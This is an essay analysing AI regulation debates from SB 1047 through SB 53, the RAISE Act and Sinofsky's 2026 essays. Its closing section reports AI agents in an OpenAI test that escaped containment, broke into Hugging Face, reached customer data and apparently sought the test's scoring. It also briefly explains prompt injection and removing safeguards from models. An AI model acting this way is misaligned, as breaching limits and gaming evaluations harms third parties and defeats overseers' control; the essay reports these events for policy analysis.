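Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" because he expected large companies to shape its definitions. In its letter, a16z objected that developers had to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury. It argued that lawyers would therefore tell start-ups to list every conceivable danger, making the documents expensive and useless, and cited research that found a similar effect in financial disclosures. Wiener removed the perjury penalty two weeks later.

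Wiener mainly answered that the bill did not apply to start-ups, because they didn't train models costing over $100 million. He added that honest mistakes are not perjury, and that moving away would not help a company that still did business in California. a16z replied that the bill's text did not tie its duties to doing business in the state. The firm concluded both that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states and that developers could avoid it by leaving California, which are somewhat conflicting claims.

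The journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote *Lies and deception*, an article that checks a16z's statements against the bill. Its clearest example is Midha's statement that developers had to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any hazardous purpose. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. The article also criticises the firm for warning of criminal liability without explaining that it applied only to people who deliberately lied to the government. Brookings found that the firm had also misread the definition of a developer when it claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning at any cost. Lovely and his co-author accepted that there was a reasonable case against the bill and named Ball as someone who made it in good faith.

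Anyone who makes the capture argument also has to explain why the bill's supposed beneficiaries fought it. Mowshowitz lists Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta among its opponents. Aaronson made this point to a reader, Seth Finkelstein, who answered that a small company might spend a fortune on lawyers and expert witnesses to show that it was under the $100 million limit. That could happen to a company that had spent close to the limit, but it is very unlikely for one that had spent $5 million.

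Companies just above the limit had more reason to complain. Mowshowitz conceded in May that such rules can protect established firms, and that this one might do so to some extent among frontier model developers. Ball gave the example of Mistral, a French start-up less than a year old that he believed had fewer than 50 employees, and objected to Mowshowitz's mentioning it alongside Meta. The only cost figure comes from Mowshowitz's thinly traded prediction market, which gave an 81 percent chance that a yearly audit would be available for under $500,000. That amount is half a percent of the cost of the cheapest covered training run, so a company like Mistral could probably have afforded the audit.

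### Open models before and after the amendments

Critics said from the start that no open model could comply with the shutdown duty, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. The spring text, which Mowshowitz quotes, limited the duty to machines in the developer's "custody, control, or possession". Wiener wrote in his July letter that he had amended the clause in June to make this "crystal clear", but the new wording was less clear, because it limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control and then mentioned "a covered model" without that limit. a16z pointed this out in August, and Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous. The final amendments added the missing words. *Lies and deception* appeared after the August changes and could fairly call the critics' claim false by then, but it was wrong to treat the claim as false all along.

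Mowshowitz thought the exemption might itself be dangerous, since nobody could shut down an open model that turned out to be harmful. By contrast, a16z worried that hackers would exploit any built-in off switch, as they exploit back doors in encryption. Mowshowitz agreed that they might, but thought having no switch was much more dangerous.

Liability for modified versions was a harder problem. Under the spring version of the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy no matter how much further training someone else had given it. Mowshowitz called this the bill's most serious flaw, because anyone could turn a weak model into a powerful one without taking on any duties. He proposed making the second developer responsible once the extra training exceeded 25 percent of the original computation or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The fine-tuning thresholds in the final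 bill served the same purpose.

The original developer still had to consider cheaper modifications, such as removing a model's safeguards. Brookings reports that this took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the best open models of the time. Ball objected that the bill required reasonable steps against misuse of modified copies but did not address what should happen if those steps made the model worse.

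Aaronson described a developer who discovers that its model can help start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the parameters. A second person uses a day of computing to remove the refusals and publishes the result. A third uses that version to kill ten million people. Aaronson blamed all three, and said that if liability stopped the first from publishing, the law would be working as it should.

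A reader, Nick Moran, replied with a harder case, in which the developer removes all virology from the training data. An attacker with a private collection of virology research trains a specialist model on it, spends $9 million fine-tuning the open model, and then spends hundreds of millions running the two together. Moran thought the bill would still hold the original developer responsible, which would make it impossible to publish even a harmless model. Mowshowitz's reading implies that it would not, because a developer was liable only if its own lack of care had caused or materially enabled the harm, and removing the virology data seems to show care. The bill's final text supports this reading. But the developer would still have had to explain in advance how its tests dealt with such modifications, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing the model.

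Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might prevent some open releases. If it held back open models more than closed ones, he wrote, that would be because the open models were more dangerous. Ball had complained that supporters were not frank about where the bill was heading, but Mowshowitz was frank on this point. After the amendments, the two sides disagreed less about how the bill would affect the most capable open models than about whether that effect would be a loss.

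### Reading a law to the letter

Ball and Mowshowitz had been arguing since February about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz accused Ball of a "maximalist anti-realist reading" that assumed officials would enforce every word without common sense. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball answered that he knew no other practical way to analyse a bill. The government does enforce some laws to the letter, he wrote, giving the building of nuclear power plants as an example. Courts can narrow a badly worded law, he added, but the lawsuits may ruin a young company first. If enforcement depends on officials' discretion, it matters who those officials are, and political pressure often influences them.

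Ball was right on one important detail, that the bill imposed precautions before training. Mowshowitz had denied this, but Ball could quote a list of duties that applied "before initiating training". Ball's literal reading works against him on perjury. He wrote that developers who wrongly declared a model safe risked four years in jail, then admitted that perjury usually requires knowingly false testimony, which is also part of the law as written. Wiener's later amendments suggest that reading the bill literally was sound, since Wiener dealt with the disputes over perjury and shutdown by changing the text rather than asking critics to trust prosecutors.

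Mowshowitz also had reservations about the bill. In May he objected that it compared a criminal using AI with one who had no access to any covered model, so once everyone used such models, almost any complex crime would look as if AI had made it possible. By August he was more concerned that the bill had become too weak. He found it "rather scary" that serious fines would come only after harm or an imminent threat, and thought the government badly needed the expertise that the abolished Frontier Model Division would have provided. He also thought the rules for computing clusters could have been a separate bill.

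He still supported the bill, and named three good reasons to oppose it: not believing in catastrophic harm, opposing regulation on principle, or thinking that negligent companies should be free to deploy AI anyway. He also allowed that he might have misjudged the costs. Ball doesn't fit the list well, because he didn't rule out a catastrophe but wanted evidence that one was becoming likely, and he supported other kinds of AI regulation.

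### Hearings, votes and the federal question

Sinofsky's complaint about the lack of public debate does not apply to SB 1047. Wiener published an outline for comment in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill for a hearing on 2 April (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024), and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did the same for a hearing on 18 June (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Both houses then voted on the bill.

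Midha said that start-ups and investors felt blindsided. Wiener replied that he had approached Y Combinator in 2023, that a16z had joined in later, and that neither had sent him a detailed proposal. The letter a16z sent in August contained many objections but no alternative wording.

Some opponents, including OpenAI, now said that Congress should deal with the subject instead of California. Aaronson and Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better but saw little chance of one soon. Ball was concerned more specifically that a developer might break federal law by giving California's attorney general its full safety plan, because safety tests for biological and nuclear risks can involve classified information. The bill made an exception where its duties conflicted with a federal contract, which would have solved part of that problem.

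## The veto, the later laws and Sinofsky's 2026 essays

SB 1047 passed both houses comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

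These two objections call for opposite changes to the law. If the threshold misses dangerous small models, as Sinofsky's complaint about computing power also implies, the remedy is to put duties on cheaper models, including those of start-ups, which a16z especially wanted to avoid. The second objection, that the threshold catches harmless uses of large models, is close to Sinofsky's 2023 case for relying on the rules of each profession. That approach works for lending or medicine but works badly for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wanted help with a weapon could ask a general-purpose chatbot, outside any setting that a regulator would class as high-risk.

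Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", whereas Sinofsky held that regulation should follow harm. Newsom called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he first wanted better evidence about what the models could do.

Newsom asked a group of experts to supply it, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047, and a16z had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Even so, the group's June 2025 report favoured public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

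### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 still barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The New York act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

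| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
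| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53, which Newsom signed, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute that he had criticised in SB 1047. It also adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, so a small company is exempt from them even if it trains a very large model. The revenue test addresses the fear that the compute threshold would catch start-ups, but not the concern that a small model could be dangerous.

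The larger change is in who sets the standard. Under SB 1047 a court could have found a developer's precautions unreasonable, whereas SB 53 has each large developer write its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its plan or making misleading statements about it, but a developer that follows a weak plan would probably avoid a penalty. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees who work on these risks, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Dean Ball said in 2024 that he favoured reporting requirements, and SB 53 is much closer to his position than SB 1047 was.

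a16z predicted that regulation would drive companies away, but no measurement of compliance costs, relocation or lost investment under SB 53 or the RAISE Act has turned up. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act has not begun to apply. Even reliable figures for SB 53 would settle only part of the dispute, because a16z warned mostly about liability and shutdown provisions, which SB 53 left out.

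### What Sinofsky argues now

Sinofsky returned to regulation in the summer of 2026 with three essays and an a16z podcast. In the podcast, "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet" (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, in *Steven Sinofsky*), he argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it. He also discusses the precautionary principle, the benefits of open source, competition with China and the possibility that existing laws address many of the risks.

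Sinofsky made nearly all of these arguments in 2023, but the circumstances have changed. In 2023 he could write, with some exaggeration, that there were no AI products on the market and therefore no problems with them. That was no longer plausible by 2026, so his case now depends more on his claim that existing law can handle the problems. Trump has also revoked the Biden order that Sinofsky attacked, and Sinofsky now objects to plans that have support in Trump's own administration, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a partisan.

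The word "yet" in the podcast's title implies that new rules might one day be justified. Sinofsky compared AI to the PC of 1990 in 2023, and he still thinks it is too early for new rules. Unless he names an event or capability that would change his mind, nobody can tell how long regulators should wait.

Microsoft, his former employer, takes a different view. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that Brad Smith wants global regulation, with incident reports and an emergency brake for developers. Sinofsky's capture argument predicts that an established company will ask for rules, but it doesn't establish that these particular rules are bad. Incident reports would be a small burden for a company with no incidents.

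### Copying a model through its answers

Sinofsky's July essay, "Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is", is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. In the subtitle, he calls the recent case for government intervention "short-sighted and technically weak".

American officials had been moving towards intervention since the spring. In April Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. She set this within the wider competition between the two countries (Toner 2026). In the same month the White House issued a memorandum against "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, and a House committee advanced a bill. By July the administration was accusing the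 Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

The day after Sinofsky's essay came out, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported a position that partly agrees with his. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended distillation as a way to make smaller and more efficient models, and condemned only covert, large-scale copying. That is narrower than a general restriction, but it may still be hard to apply, since a company harvesting answers and a company with many customers both send a provider many questions.

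Sokhansanj, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, asks how much distillation contributes to the threat, and thinks policymakers should find out before they lock in new restrictions on models. This is the best version of Sinofsky's objection because it identifies a gap in the evidence. Toner's evidence establishes that the copying happens, but not how far behind the Chinese companies would be without it.

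Distillation also matters to the earlier dispute over compute thresholds, because a distilled model can gain some of the abilities of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP while using far less compute itself. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Sinofsky was right that computing power alone would become a worse guide to ability. But for anyone who wants to regulate dangerous models, this is a reason to regulate distilled models too, which he opposes.

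### The government's hand

In September Sinofsky returned to encryption, his favourite precedent, in "Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…", an essay on the American government's record of controlling a technology and then abusing it. In *AI regulation*, Mark Neely (2026), an Australian adviser on AI governance, draws the lesson from the essay that rules written before people agree on how a technology fails tend to lock in the wrong remedy and are very hard to remove.

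Three years earlier this fear had rested mostly on history, but by September there was a current example. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. The department acted by letter, using the kind of export-control powers the government had once used against encryption software. Sinofsky's objections to the process behind Biden's order all apply with more force here, since Biden had asked developers for reports and this directive took products off the market.

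In December, an Axios report, reproduced in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), described months of private talks between the administration and the leading labs. The labs had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

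Sinofsky could fairly object to the secrecy. His precedent of encryption controls fits the substance less well, because in the 1990s the government was trying to keep strong encryption out of people's hands, while in December 2026 the NSA was publicly urging organisations to upgrade their encryption. A government can misuse its power over a technology, but it can also be the only body able to ask several competitors to hold back a dangerous result. The history of encryption controls doesn't help us tell these cases apart in advance.

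### Speed and scale

Sinofsky argues in the subtitle of his August essay that AI changes the speed and scale of security problems but not their basic nature. The main title, "Armageddon by Anthropomorphism", continues his June 2025 complaint that treating AI as human had been bad for the technology.

Some people in the security industry agree with Sinofsky about the attacks themselves. Rob Lefferts, a Microsoft security executive, says in CRN's *Microsoft's Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks* that the attacks "aren't unique or different" and that companies need the same monitoring as before.

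MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) goes further and doubts that even the speed is new. According to the article, most attacks were already automated, and criminals can rent malware, phishing and access to company networks more cheaply than they can build them with AI. The most damaging attacks tend to be those that people still carry out partly by hand. The article appeared in September, and events in October counted against its argument. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, describes a surge of hacking after the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and blames the abilities of the latest AI models. He calls those days probably the worst ever for cybersecurity. He is a fierce critic of the AI labs and was writing during the events, so his ranking deserves some caution,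 though the surge itself was front-page news.

The technology itself provides at least one exception to Sinofsky's thesis. Language models follow instructions they find in the text they process, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page and have the victim's own software carry it out. This is known as prompt injection. hiblick (2026), in *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, calls it "an entirely new class of security weakness", but also compares it with the way confidence tricksters have always manipulated people. The comparison leaves open whether the weakness is new in nature, but it is a new problem for a company that has just given such a system access to its files.

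Even if Sinofsky is entirely right about the nature of the problem, that does little to settle whether to regulate, because laws often address speed and scale. Lefferts, in the same interview, says that autonomous attacks completely change the situation because defenders have less time to respond. The Guardian's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) argues that institutions' systems were designed for a human pace of thinking, and that a flood of newly found flaws can overwhelm them even though each flaw is of a familiar kind. A software maker that can fix ten serious flaws a month will fall behind if it receives a thousand.

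Making attacks easier also changes who can carry them out. A second essay, The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), argues that AI is rapidly changing how what people can do relates to what they know how to do. One reader objected that the problem was scale rather than skill. The distinction makes little difference to a lawmaker, since both mean more attackers. SB 1047's cyberattack provision likewise depended on how much damage an attack did, regardless of how old the method was.

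Sinofsky's own example of good regulation by experience is awkward for his argument here. Microsoft began Trustworthy Computing in 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread around the world through flaws in its software. The company did learn from those failures, but its customers bore much of the damage.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the test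 was scored.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, which human hackers have used for decades. The incident supports Sinofsky on technique, but it differs from ordinary hacks because nobody ordered it. Security law and practice mostly assume a hostile person, whereas here a company was running an experiment that it believed it had contained.

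California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The law of public nuisance lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. California has used it boldly before, for example to make paint companies pay for lead paint cleanup.

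Bonta agrees with Sinofsky about anthropomorphism and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But if the software has no will of its own, only the developer that built and ran it can be blamed. That is hard to reconcile with the position of Sinofsky's a16z colleague Anjney Midha, who demands that there be no liability at the level of the model.

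The suit is some evidence that existing law is enough, since the state could go to court four months after the incident without a special AI statute, much as Sinofsky would expect. Neely also thinks that the law on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure already covers such harms. Of the three, computer misuse law fits this case least well, because hacking laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, while Bonta's case rests on poor safeguards and misleading assurances.

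The remedies are less reassuring. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can instead count the people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the profits from the alleged practices and an order to change them. These remedies would all come after the attack, and no court has ruled on them yet.

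Existing law looks weakest at getting information to the state, because a state that depends on subpoenas has to know that something has gone wrong before it can ask about it. Bonta says that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with redacted messages and material already public. He also says that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

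SB 53 only partly fills this gap. Its duty to report a loss of control applies when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, which did not happen here. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting without a user's request if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But its ban on releasing risky models would not have prevented an accident during testing.

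The SB 53 provision that best fits the case requires a large developer to follow its published safety plan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The heading of his complaint cites only the two older laws, but the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it wanted practical safety standards for the whole industry. If the problem is as common as OpenAI says, a suit against one company is a poor way to deal with it, and OpenAI's defence supports a general rule.
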